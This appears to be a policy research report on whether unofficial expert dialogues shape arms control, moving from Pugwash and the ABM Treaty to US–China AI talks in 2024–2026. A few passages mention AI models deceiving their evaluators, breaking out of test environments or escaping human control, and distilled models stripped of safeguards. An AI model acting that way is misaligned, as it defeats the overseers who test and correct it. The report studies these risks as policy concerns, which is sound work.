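| Claim about the unofficial talks | Evidence to look for | What historians have found | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| They produced a new policy idea | An idea that nobody held before the meetings | The Americans already held the idea when they arrived | None |
| They changed participants' views | The same people on record before and after | The head of the Soviet delegation moved from scepticism to sympathy during 1964 | Strong |
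| Those views would not have changed anyway | People who stayed away and kept the old view | Some Soviet citizens who never attended also turned against missile defence | Weak |
| Participants changed their government's position | Advice to leaders, followed by a decision based on it | Good access to leaders, but very few records of advice | Weak |
| They let governments share information and built trust | Messages about military plans; lasting personal ties | No such messages; close ties between scientists | None for information, strong for ties |
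| They advanced a solution that was good for both sides | Lower risk after the treaty | Better relations, but probably little direct effect on the arms race | Weak |

The evidence that Soviet scientists changed their minds is the best in the chain. Two American scientists who met the head of the Soviet delegation before and after he changed his view thought the meetings in between had persuaded him, although sources differ somewhat on what he believed. Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers* also describes a later letter in which a group from the Soviet Academy of Sciences recalled that American physicists had helped change the minds of senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s. The group was writing more than ten years after the treaty to American scientists whose help it wanted, so it had some reason to be generous in crediting them.

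It is harder to show that these scientists would not have changed their minds without the meetings. They could read American journals, and some Soviet citizens reached the same conclusion by reading and thinking for themselves. But American articles discussed missile defence in terms of American interests. At a meeting, a Soviet physicist could ask what limits would do for the Soviet Union, come back with objections a few months later, and judge whether the person answering was sincere. The people persuaded by reading alone also seem to have been unusually independent of official opinion. The meetings probably made a difference to more conventional scientists, who were the ones with access to the leadership.

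The evidence is weakest on how the scientists' ideas reached Soviet leaders. Pugwash participants had personal or institutional connections to Brezhnev, Kosygin and the government's arms control commission, sometimes through senior colleagues whom the leaders respected. One participant was a KGB agent who could have reported directly to the leadership. Von Hippel credits two prominent Soviet physicists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, with helping to persuade their government. However, historians have found almost no evidence of what either man told a Soviet leader.

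Soviet officials began to use the American argument, in public and in private messages to Washington. Someone had evidently explained it to them, but it could have been McNamara. Officials who wanted an agreement also had reason to present their position in terms the Americans liked, so they may have adopted the vocabulary without sharing the causal belief.

The most explicit Soviet document is a draft report on fifteen years of Pugwash, prepared for the Academy of Sciences' governing body and preserved among Millionshchikov's papers. It dates from September 1972, four months after the ABM Treaty was signed. According to Evangelista's summary, Millionshchikov believed that six agreements had resulted from Pugwash proposals, including the treaty and the ban on biological weapons. The report is evidence that at least one well-placed participant believed the talks had influenced governments.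 But he was reporting after the event to the institution that had sent the delegation, and he claimed a share in almost every arms control success of the previous decade.

Pugwash's current members make similar claims. Tim Street, the secretary of British Pugwash, writes that many people credit the conferences with laying the foundations for several treaties. His best example of an original idea comes from 1962, when American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting worked out how sealed "black boxes" of instruments could monitor earth tremors and so help police a ban on nuclear tests. Street says this influenced the test ban treaty of 1963, but that treaty left underground tests legal, and those were the tests the boxes would have detected. The scientists may have helped keep the negotiations going, but governments did not need their invention for the treaty they signed.

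### Other reasons for the Soviet decision

Soviet leaders had several reasons to limit missile defences that owed nothing to Pugwash.

The arms race was expensive, and the Soviet Union, with its smaller economy, found it harder to afford. Nikita Khrushchev, Brezhnev's predecessor, said in 1960 that missiles were not cucumbers, because nobody could eat them and a country needed only so many. Cost explains why a Soviet leader would want to limit weapons, but not why he would choose to limit defences while continuing to build warheads rapidly.

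Parity explains the timing better. When the Americans raised the subject in 1967, the Soviet Union was still behind in long-range missiles, and a freeze would have kept it behind. By 1972 it had caught up, so Soviet leaders could accept equal limits whatever they thought of the theory of stability.

Brezhnev and Kosygin also wanted détente with Washington, and almost any arms control agreement would have helped. This led them to seek one, but it seems unlikely that they would have given up a weapon they believed in just to improve relations.

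Soviet leaders may not have believed in missile defence. Their own projects had gone badly, and internal assessments had found the technology unviable. If all the technical advisers were pessimistic by the time the negotiations began, the leadership was giving up something that did not work in return for a diplomatic success, and it would have agreed to the treaty even if it had never heard of strategic stability. If some advisers remained optimistic, as Evangelista believes, then the other motives were not quite enough to secure agreement, and the scientists' warnings may have been decisive. The surviving evidence supports both readings about equally well.

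These explanations also partly overlap with the scientists' influence. American physicists had argued from the start that building a missile defence would be dangerous and that simple countermeasures would defeat it. A Soviet adviser who told Brezhnev that the system could not work might have concluded this from failed tests, conversations with Americans, or both.

Soviet military thinking also changed during the 1960s, moving from forestalling an American attack towards ensuring that the country could retaliate after one. This made the case against missile defence easier to accept. Pugwash scientists may have contributed a little to the shift, but much of the impetus came from the armed forces.

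The scientists most likely gave Soviet leaders one more reason to do what they were already inclined to do, while the decision was still open. That could have been enough to change the result. But the case is not clear proof that experts gave a government a new aim, and historians chose to study it because it ended in success.

### How far governments steered their delegations

Participants liked to say that they represented "nobody but ourselves", in Rotblat's phrase. According to the collection introduced by Kraft and colleagues, this was often untrue. The Chinese and Czechoslovak governments vetted their delegates for political reliability, gave them instructions and goals, and had officials brief them before each conference and debrief them afterwards. China used Pugwash to improve its image as a peaceful country while it was developing nuclear weapons. Both countries' attendance rose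 and fell in the 1960s as their relations with Moscow deteriorated.

The Soviet government had similar intentions. In the early years it hoped to use the conferences for propaganda and tried to dictate what its delegates said, with mixed success. Its control had loosened by the time missile defence came up, which makes it more plausible that the Soviet scientists were expressing their own views. The public disagreement in 1967 between a Soviet scientist and a Soviet military official also supports this, since a tightly controlled delegation would probably have kept it private.

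Some Western participants also had ties to their governments. Austria helped host and pay for two early conferences partly because it wanted to become a centre of nuclear diplomacy. In Britain, by contrast, Russell and Rotblat were political outsiders whom the government and its nuclear establishment viewed with suspicion. They could speak freely but had few contacts in government.

State supervision both weakened and strengthened the case for Track II. Supervised delegates' stated opinions are less trustworthy as evidence that they have changed their minds, but delegates whom officials debrief after every meeting have a reliable way to get an argument into government. The Soviet physicists of the mid-1960s were unusual in having both some freedom to be persuaded and excellent access to officials afterwards.

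Kraft and colleagues also doubt that Pugwash was an epistemic community as Haas defines one. They see it as a looser association held together by professional training and some common values. The Japanese case shows why the definition is hard to apply. Pugwash accepted nuclear deterrence as a starting point for disarmament, but critics in Japan thought this turned a "balance of terror" into a principle of peace. The smaller American community in Adler's account, perhaps together with the Soviet physicists it persuaded, fits Haas's definition better than Pugwash as a whole.

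### What carries over to AI

Several writers have looked to nuclear arms control for guidance on AI. Matthijs Maas makes the most direct comparison in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019), drawing three lessons for military AI. First, states can slow the spread of a weapon by building institutions around a norm against it. Second, organised epistemic communities can be effective in prompting arms control. Third, many military AI systems will remain prone to "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures caused by parts of a complex system interacting in ways nobody foresaw.

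Maas based the lesson about experts on Adler's work, so it is not a second case for expert influence. Maas concludes from the lesson about accidents that assurances of "meaningful human control" are largely inadequate, because a person nominally in charge may not understand what the system is doing in time to stop it. Experts from rival countries could therefore agree on human control as a remedy, persuade both governments to adopt it, and still leave much of the danger in place.

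AI does resemble missile defence in the 1960s in one important way. Leaders depend on experts' models of something that has not happened, which was then a nuclear war between two armed powers and is now an advanced AI system escaping human control. A similar arms race argument also applies. A government that thinks its rival is about to gain a decisive lead in AI may rush its own systems into use with less testing, much as the planners in the example built extra warheads against interceptors that might not work.

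The differences are larger. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) attributes the success or failure of past arms control to whether states wanted a limit and whether they could make one work. States weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible or destabilising they think it is. By 1972 the two sides saw little value in missile defence, since the Soviet leadership had reason to doubt the technology and the United States had no plans for a system that could stop a full Soviet attack. By contrast, the two governments now competing over frontier AI expect it to bring them great economic and military power.

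A limit on missile defences was also practical because the treaty restricted launchers, interceptors and large radars at named places, and each side could check most of this with satellites. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine because it is a general-purpose technology with many civilian uses. Satellite images might reveal a large data centre, but not whether its computers were training a system for a weapon or for a translation service.

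Evangelista has asked which lessons of the Soviet case might apply to nuclear talks between the United States and China, and his points also bear on AI. A few meetings could make a great difference to Soviet and American scientists because they had hardly any other contact. Chinese and American scientists have many more connections, so each additional meeting probably adds less. The Soviet economy was smaller than the American one and in relative decline from the 1970s, whereas China's is strong and has been growing relative to America's. Beijing therefore has less reason than Moscow had to limit competition to save money. Disputes over trade, the South China Sea or human rights could delay cooperation, as the invasion of Czechoslovakia did in 1968.

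Evangelista leaves open whether Chinese scientists have the privileged access that Soviet physicists had, and whether Chinese leaders could act on their advice if the security establishment objected. He notes that scientists in the United States have always had to compete with other groups for policymakers' attention. On AI, those groups include the companies whose products regulation would restrict.

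The closest AI equivalent to missile defence would be a use that both militaries already distrust, such as letting a model decide to launch nuclear weapons. Experts might help the two governments rule this out, because neither would give up much. Limiting the training of the most capable models would require both to forgo something they badly want, and the Soviet physicists may never have had to ask Brezhnev for a concession like that.

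## How strategic rivalry limits expert influence

Even after experts persuade their own government, strategic rivalry can lead it to reverse the policy. A president can drop a safety rule because the other country seems to be catching up, and a party leadership can decide that the rule was always meant to put their country at a disadvantage. The researchers who developed the theory of epistemic communities expected such reversals and limited their claims about expert influence accordingly.

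### What Haas and Ikenberry conceded

Haas wrote in 1992 that networks of experts affect the form of particular policies, but how far states follow the experts' preferences "remains strongly conditioned by the distribution of power internationally". He had reason for caution, because earlier research had found that governments were no more willing to give up autonomy on technical matters than on security, and became less willing to coordinate once they noticed the political drawbacks.

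Haas drew this concession partly from Ikenberry's (1992) *A World Economy Restored*, a study in the same special issue of how Britain and the United States planned the postwar economy. The State Department wanted free trade, while the British war cabinet wanted to protect full employment and was considering keeping the empire's preferential tariffs. Trade talks deadlocked. Economists and officials around the two treasuries, led by John Maynard Keynes and Harry Dexter White, then shifted the negotiations to exchange rates and credit, where Keynesian economics offered a middle way between free markets and state controls. These negotiations produced the Bretton Woods agreement of 1944.

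According to Haas, the case shows that experts could agree only in areas "removed from the political whirl". Ikenberry himself gives politics a larger and more helpful role. The experts chose a less contested subject, but their plan succeeded because it appealed to people who disagreed about almost everything else. Free traders liked it because it would expand trade, and planners liked it because it would bring Keynesian management to the world economy.

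American power still limited the experts' influence. Ikenberry argues that it is probably enough to explain why the postwar economy was open, while the experts influenced what kind of openness it had. Keynes proposed an international clearing union with $25 billion to $30 billion of a new currency, and wanted creditor countries to share the burden of correcting imbalances. White's plan was much less generous and capped creditors' liability. Many of the compromises favoured White, whose country was the main creditor. In September 1943 Britain gave up unlimited liability for creditors, and the rest was fairly easy to settle.

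Ikenberry doubts that these experts fully qualified as an epistemic community, because policymakers had recruited them and they came together only during the negotiations. They also had an unusual opportunity, since the war had forced governments to make new rules when few people wanted the old ones back. Their countries were allies in that war, whereas the United States and China are not fighting a war together, so power is likely to matter more between them.

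For AI, the case suggests that experts should look for subjects on which the governments have not yet taken fixed positions. This is difficult when the governments' worst disputes concern AI itself.

### The disputes over chips and distillation

The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, a policy that Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe as explicitly designed to protect an American advantage in AI. The other dispute is about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. In an April 2026 memo, the White House accused Chinese actors of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" and stripping out safety protections in the process, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).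 The memo did not accuse the Chinese government of endorsing this. By September, according to KPBS, the Trump administration was threatening sanctions, and Beijing was accusing Washington of using a "Cold War playbook" to hold Chinese AI back.

Chip export controls had already disrupted the official talks in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to the controls.

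### Gaining less than the rival

Realists in international relations hold that states must protect themselves because no higher authority will, and they use this to explain why rivals reject agreements that would benefit both. Kenneth Waltz wrote that even large gains for both sides will not bring cooperation while each fears how the other will use its increased capabilities (quoted in Open University teaching material). Joseph Grieco developed the point in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). He says that a state will refuse to join an arrangement, leave it or sharply limit its commitment if it believes its partners are gaining more (quoted in Lieshout).

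Suppose the country leading in AI and the country behind it are considering a rule that would require developers to test frontier models and hold back dangerous ones. The numbers below are invented and show each country's gain compared with having no rule.

| Outcome | Leader's gain | Follower's gain | Change in the leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither adopts the rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both adopt it | 3 | 5 | −2 |
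| Only the leader adopts it | −2 | 4 | −6 |
| Only the follower adopts it | 2 | −2 | +4 |

The follower gains more from a joint rule because the leader has more models to hold back. If both countries cared only about their own gains, they would adopt the rule and keep to it. The leader would get 3 by complying and 2 by cheating, and the follower would get 5 by complying and 4 by cheating.

Now suppose that the leader also cares about its advantage:

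value to the leader = its own gain + *k* × the change in its advantage,

where *k* is the weight it gives to staying ahead. If *k* is 0.5, the joint rule is worth 3 − 1 = 2, so the leader prefers it to no rule. But cheating while the follower complies is worth 2 + 2 = 4, so the leader has a reason to sign the rule and break it. If *k* is 2, the joint rule is worth 3 − 4 = −1, and the leader will not sign even if it trusts the follower completely.

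In the first case, experts can help by designing checks that would detect cheating. In the second case, the leader may fully understand the rule and reject it for that reason.

The chip controls show that staying ahead matters to Washington, because it forgoes sales to slow a rival. If Chinese companies can cheaply copy American models through distillation, a rule that slows American developers shrinks the US lead even more. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on AI governance, because they saw AI as a "winner-takes-all race".

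The country that is behind also has a reason to object, because a limit on further development could make its position permanent. *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, a Project Syndicate commentary written after the Geneva talks, reports that many Chinese specialists regard the American negotiating strategy as disingenuous, or as a ploy to "lock China into second place". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says that Chinese officials naturally see a trap in any American initiative that would limit a capability. When American AI companies called for a global slowdown in September 2026, KPBS reported that the idea was poorly received in China. Soviet leaders were more willing to accept limits on missiles once they had caught up with the United States.

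But states do not always care this much about relative position. In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), the political scientist Robert Powell argues that their concern depends on the constraints they face, whereas others had attributed it to fixed preferences. In the example, *k* would then vary with the subject of the agreement. It should be higher for a limit on training the most capable models than for a promise not to let AI decide on a nuclear launch, where it should be low because neither side would give up an advantage it could do much with.

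The two countries may also be competing for different things. Scott Kennedy, a China specialist who takes part in Track II talks, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese believe there are several races and concentrate on using AI in manufacturing, robotics and the rest of the economy, while Americans concentrate on artificial general intelligence. If so, a limit on the most powerful models would hold China back less than Americans assume. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts this account. He points out that leaders of China's top laboratories have complained of too little computing power, which suggests that China is behind because of this shortage.

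### Experts who want to win the race

A government that rejects the advice of safety scientists can listen to other experts instead. Haas observed that when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions, governments have tended to settle issues on political grounds more than technical ones. Studies of science policy in the United States had found that scientists' influence was slight and did not last.

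People who want the United States to win the AI race have causal beliefs of their own. Many in the American industry expect that the first company to build artificial general intelligence will have a system that keeps improving itself and leaves every competitor behind. If they are right, slowing down could be more dangerous than speeding up. They can also cite past agreements. The Los Angeles Times notes that Washington now believes two of them, on China's entry into the World Trade Organization and on cybersecurity under Barack Obama, put American companies at a disadvantage. A group that shared these beliefs and a policy based on them could meet Haas's criteria as well as the safety scientists do. No experiment can yet show which group is right about what happens after someone wins.

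In China, the leadership also decides which experts have influence. According to Project Syndicate, party leaders consider international talks on AI too important to leave to technical specialists or chief executives, who have had limited influence on such questions since the state's crackdown on technology companies in 2021 and 2022. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side of the official dialogue, so relations with the United States took priority over AI.

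Distillation shows how the definition of a problem can determine which experts officials consult. A copied model with its safeguards removed is both a commercial loss and a danger to the public, and the White House memo cited both. An official concerned mainly with theft will consult trade lawyers and export control specialists, while one concerned mainly with the missing safeguards might consult the scientists who attend the International Dialogues on AI Safety. By September the administration was talking about stolen intellectual property and sanctions, which favoured the trade lawyers.

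A government's choice of experts can change quickly, however. Sullivan says the incoming Trump team did not seem particularly interested when he told them they should continue the AI dialogue with China. In May 2026 he told the Los Angeles Times that this had "all changed in the past few weeks". The reason was Mythos, an Anthropic model that people in industry and government regarded as an unprecedented cyberweapon. Mythos alarmed both governments, and officials began to explore an emergency channel for AI.

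Sullivan's advice had been available for more than a year before the model made officials want it. This timing fits Haas's expectation that governments seek advice after a shock and Cross's view that experts need to be in place beforehand. It also means the experts deserve less credit for the change itself.

### Experts who speak for their governments

Project Syndicate reports that few experts in China now dare to contradict national policy in public, although they debate constantly among themselves. The head of OpenAI can travel the world calling for a different kind of AI governance, but the founder of Alibaba cannot. Some Chinese institutions are also part of the state or close to it. The China AI Development and Safety Research Network, founded in February 2025, includes two agencies with direct government ties, according to China Focus. Guest and colleagues cite the Beijing Academy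 of Artificial Intelligence, a leading developer of frontier models in 2023 that received money from the central and city governments. They think the United States may have had no equivalent.

Western participants therefore have reason to discount what they hear. If Chinese scientists would have to say that humans must control AI even if they disagreed, the statement is weak evidence of what they believe.

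Chinese participants can be just as suspicious, since many of their American counterparts are retired generals and former security officials. An American who argues that advanced AI is too dangerous to spread is also giving a reason to keep advanced chips from China, whether or not that is the intention. According to Project Syndicate, many Chinese specialists see the risks as rather abstract or distant, while export controls are already harming their industry.

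Closeness to the state also has advantages. The Soviet physicists used their access to argue against missile defence. Listeners also need not discount everything equally, since people usually find a statement more believable when it goes against the speaker's interests. Jack Shanahan, the retired general in the military AI dialogue, told KPBS that Chinese participants had begun to admit that their country was behind in some areas but wanted the dialogue anyway. He took this as a real change. But the admission may harm China's interests less than it seems. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in US–China diplomacy in which Beijing says it is behind and obtains concessions as a result.

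Technical claims depend less on trust, because each side can check them itself. If a Chinese laboratory describes a test that a model failed, an American laboratory can repeat the test without deciding whether to trust the Chinese scientists. Distillation is harder to discuss this way. A scientist from an accused company could hardly confirm the practice in front of Americans, even under a confidentiality rule. University researchers may have more freedom, since Washington has not formally blamed the Chinese government.

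### Missing people and missing facts

Secrecy and legal risk keep some of the best-informed people away from Track II dialogues. According to Bucknall and colleagues, academics who work with researchers in a rival country typically have to consider whether someone could misuse the research and whether their collaborators have military links. Their institutions may also ask them to check names against sanctions lists and consult the US list of goods under export control. These checks do not forbid a conversation, but they may discourage a cautious university from approving one. If Washington carries out its threat of sanctions over distillation, it will probably become harder to invite researchers at the companies concerned, who know best how those companies train their models and what happens to the safeguards.

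Some people avoid Track II dialogues for political reasons. Guest and colleagues warn that participants may appear to be dealing with an adversary, which could damage their careers and make safety experts less influential at home. They recall that Lyndon Johnson's administration avoided Pugwash because it feared attacks for associating with "communist stooges".

Even experts who attend Track II dialogues cannot discuss everything they know. To estimate what an AI-assisted cyberattack could do to a country's power grid, for example, researchers may need to know where the grid is vulnerable. No government would want its experts to share that information with a rival.

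On the other hand, much AI research is public, and American and Chinese scientists already work together. Bucknall and colleagues report that they collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other two countries. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the most frequent foreign partner of Americans writing about AI safety, although most American papers on the subject have no foreign authors.

Organisers can lower the political risk by inviting people from other countries, so that the meeting looks less like a private arrangement between adversaries. Guest and colleagues recommend this, but note that inviting the best specialists could leave the Chinese participants outnumbered by those from American allies. Among the ten countries that produced the most AI research, India was the only one besides the United States and China that was not a clear American ally.

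Secrecy probably matters little for a declaration of principle, which anyone can draft from public knowledge. It matters much more for a rule with a numerical threshold, because the people setting the number need to know what the models can do.

### Leaks and excuses

A safety dialogue might make AI more dangerous. Guest and colleagues worry that participants could pass on insights about how to build more powerful systems, which might speed up progress at the frontier and spread the knowledge more widely. Companies would stop sending people if they feared this would happen.

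They also worry about the effect of the warnings. An argument that AI could cause a catastrophe is usually also an argument that AI will be very powerful. The three writers and people they know have repeatedly seen listeners react to such warnings by becoming more eager for their own group to build it faster. This evidence is anecdotal, but a dialogue could plausibly backfire in the same way.

They advise organisers to ban technical specifics, choose participants who will respect the ban, and spend little time on military uses, because that topic encourages people to think about winning. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue cannot follow the last piece of advice, because its subject is military AI.

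The accusations of distillation make leaks seem more likely, but they also suggest that meetings are a comparatively small danger. A company that can learn from a rival's model by sending it questions over the internet has little need for meetings where nobody may discuss technical details. The former American officials whom Chow cites argued that Washington can learn from talks too.

A government might also use dialogue as an excuse for doing nothing. A Project Syndicate article predicts that both countries will keep endorsing dialogue without committing to it, since each wants the rest of the world to see it talking. Kennedy told KPBS that Track II can "buy time" and prepare for new engagement but cannot make up for a lack of leadership. Beijing could use meetings on safety to press for relief from the chip controls, and Washington could use them to look responsible while tightening those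 controls.

Track II dialogue could do harm if it led a government to avoid action it would otherwise have taken, but there is no obvious case in which either government dropped a planned AI rule because experts were already talking. The more likely harm is that funders and scientists spend years on meetings when they could have been pressing their own governments directly.

### Safety research that rivals could share

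Bucknall and colleagues tried to find out where technical cooperation would be least dangerous. They ask whether working together in a given area would:

- advance dangerous AI capabilities worldwide
- help a rival to improve its capabilities relative to one's own
- reveal secrets about other strategic technology
- give a malicious partner a chance to do damage

They apply these questions to four areas and find two of them less challenging than the others.

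| Area | Example | Main worry | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about hardware and security; a hidden flaw lets a cheat appear to comply | Less challenging |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | States and companies shape standards to suit themselves | Less challenging |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing centre for safety research | A partner misuses it or tampers with it | More challenging |
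| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | Testers reveal how to get more out of a model, or share security secrets | More challenging |

Verification suits cooperation between rivals because it can confirm a claim without revealing much else. Bucknall and colleagues compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over one another's territory using certified sensors of an agreed resolution. They suggest guarding against hidden flaws in verification tools by developing them in the open and paying people to find faults. Protocols are also suitable because they mostly consist of what both sides already know.

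Evaluations are a harder area for rivals to discuss because testers try to get the best possible performance out of a model, and their methods may also help developers improve it. For instance, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and some developers then built the instruction into their products. The risk of helping a rival depends on the subject. Rivals could compare how often their models produce false or biased answers without revealing secrets. These differences in risk do not mean that dialogues should avoid the harder areas.

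The researchers reached these conclusions by reasoning through examples, without measuring the risks or weighing them against the benefits. Some of them, including Siddiqui and Yoshua Bengio, also have a stake in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which gives them an interest in finding room for cooperation.

Ebner, Jamal and colleagues (2026) surveyed and interviewed experts for *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student project at the Geneva Graduate Institute. They similarly found that cooperation was most feasible in less technically sensitive areas, such as incident reporting and common lists of risks. Their main case study was Latin America, so this finding only weakly supports a conclusion about the United States and China.

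The expert work that is safest for rival states also tends to change the least. Two governments could adopt a common definition of an AI incident without altering how anyone trains a model. Work on verification would matter more, since it could make a binding rule possible with a country that would sign but might cheat.

The dispute over chip exports may make verification harder to agree on than the technical risks alone would. Inspectors who counted the chips in a Chinese data centre would also learn how well China had got around American export controls, so Beijing might refuse an inspection that its own scientists considered harmless. A shared computing centre would be even harder to agree on, because it could give Chinese researchers access to the chips Washington wants to keep from them.

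### When both sides fear the same thing

Rivalry can also make governments want a common understanding. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized detonation of nuclear weapons. Americans were safer if Soviet weapons could not go off by mistake, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

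In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) explains that rivals are most likely to cooperate when they would gain a lot from cooperating and lose a lot if neither did. Cooperation is also more likely when each side would gain little by exploiting the other, would lose little if exploited, and expects the other to cooperate. Experts can affect some of these conditions by changing what governments believe about the danger.

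In the earlier example, a leader with a *k* of 2 refused the joint rule. Suppose experts convince both governments that without the rule, an accident will probably take 20 points from each of them, and that neither can prevent it alone. The joint rule is then worth 23 to the leader and 25 to the follower. The leader still loses 2 points of its advantage, which its *k* of 2 doubles to 4, so it values the rule at 23 − 4 = 19. Cheating while the follower complies is worth only 2 + 8 = 10. The leader therefore has reason to sign the rule and keep it, even though it cares as much as before about staying ahead.

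Something like this may have begun in 2026. Samm Sacks told KPBS that she heard a sense of "shared vulnerability" at several AI dialogues she attended in China that summer. China's cybersecurity standards committee has published guidance that mentions models deceiving their evaluators, breaking out of test environments and improving themselves, according to The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. In 2024, the Chinese delegation in Geneva had treated such dangers as theoretical.

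A common enemy can have a similar effect. The United States and China have agreed to work together against money laundering through cryptocurrency. Project Syndicate credits Track II dialogue and police cooperation with some progress against Chinese fentanyl factories, after Biden and Xi reached a political agreement. The experts in that case helped carry out a decision the leaders had already made. The scientists' London statement also relied on a common enemy, in this case non-state attackers. In Brookings' July 2026 discussion, two American participants in Track II dialogues named cyber and biological risks as shared concerns despite the competition.

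The same event can increase both the sense of shared danger and the fear of falling behind. Mythos alarmed Beijing and Washington enough to revive talks, but Remler says it also impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair" about catching up. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude from the model that the two countries need a safety rule, but that China needs more chips before it agrees to one. Sarah Beran told KPBS that fear of "chokepoints" and of being held back makes AI one of the hardest subjects for the two countries to discuss, though she thinks none is more important.

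## Agreements between the United States and China on AI, 2024 to 2026

The American and Chinese governments reached some agreement on AI despite their rivalry. They took five official steps between May 2024 and November 2026, none of which is a binding rule. The table grades each step by how much the two governments committed to, leaving aside for now who gave them the idea.

| Step | What the governments undertook | Grade |
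|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | To meet and exchange views | Opening talks |
| Lima, November 2024 | To keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control | Joint declaration |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To hold official talks on AI | Opening talks |
| Washington, September 2026 | To continue the talks and set up a channel for AI incidents | Opening talks, with a working mechanism promised |
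| Shenzhen, November 2026 | According to the US Treasury Secretary, to keep humans involved in military decisions | Short of a joint declaration |

### Geneva and Lima

The Geneva talks produced no commitments from either government, and there was no second round. Ryan Hass, a former White House official who directs the China center at Brookings, calls the talks "shambolic". He blames poor diplomatic preparation, which left the delegations with different expectations of the agenda and outcome.

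On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The declaration covers only the final decision. A military would still comply if AI read the radar data, judged whether an attack was under way and recommended a response, as long as a person gave the order. Neither country has to show the other how it makes such decisions.

The aisafetychina newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises a proposal by Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University to build on the declaration. Sun would extend the declaration's commitment to other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, and add detailed procedures for assessing and controlling the risks. The two governments have not publicly agreed to either step.

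### Beijing and Washington

After Geneva, the two governments held no official talks on AI for more than two years. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) finds this gap remarkable given how fast AI was developing and how many incidents involved frontier systems.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. A few days later, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The announcement contained no agenda. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Bessent expected talks within four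 to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin.

American and Chinese officials held the first round of dialogue on AI in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then came to Washington for a state visit. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. The White House published its list of results late that evening, and the Chinese State Council published its own the next day.

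The two lists match on substance. Both include a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits, another round in or by November, and a channel for incidents. But the American text refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese text to AI, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows by quoting both. The White House had announced that the two leaders agreed to use Trump's preferred term. Many researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so an "SI incident" could be much rarer than an "AI incident". The governments presumably mean the same thing, but the Brookings–Tsinghua glossaries were supposed to expose this kind of mismatch.

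Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said he would rather not open up American AI to China while the United States was ahead.

### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day, Bessent announced on American television that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he described the agreement in two ways, saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no major military operation should start without human involvement.

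These are different commitments. If a commander launches a swarm of drones that then choose their own targets, the order to launch would satisfy the second version but arguably not the first. The Czech news site Centrum.cz, in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, asks whether a human would have to approve each strike or only the operation. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

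The Chinese account is more general. Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to a Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese Foreign Ministry did not mention any limits on military systems. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that the understanding was not included in any written statement after the talks. On the same trip, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did issue a joint statement covering nuclear risk reduction and several other subjects, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Until Beijing confirms what Bessent said about military decisions, the Shenzhen understanding falls short of a joint declaration.

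On the day he met Xi, Trump told the APEC summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it, according to Anews' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). But Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), in The Epoch Times, reports that Trump later told Fox News he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. The two remarks are compatible if Trump would accept a limited bargain with China but not rules made by an international body, and neither commits him to any particular regulation.

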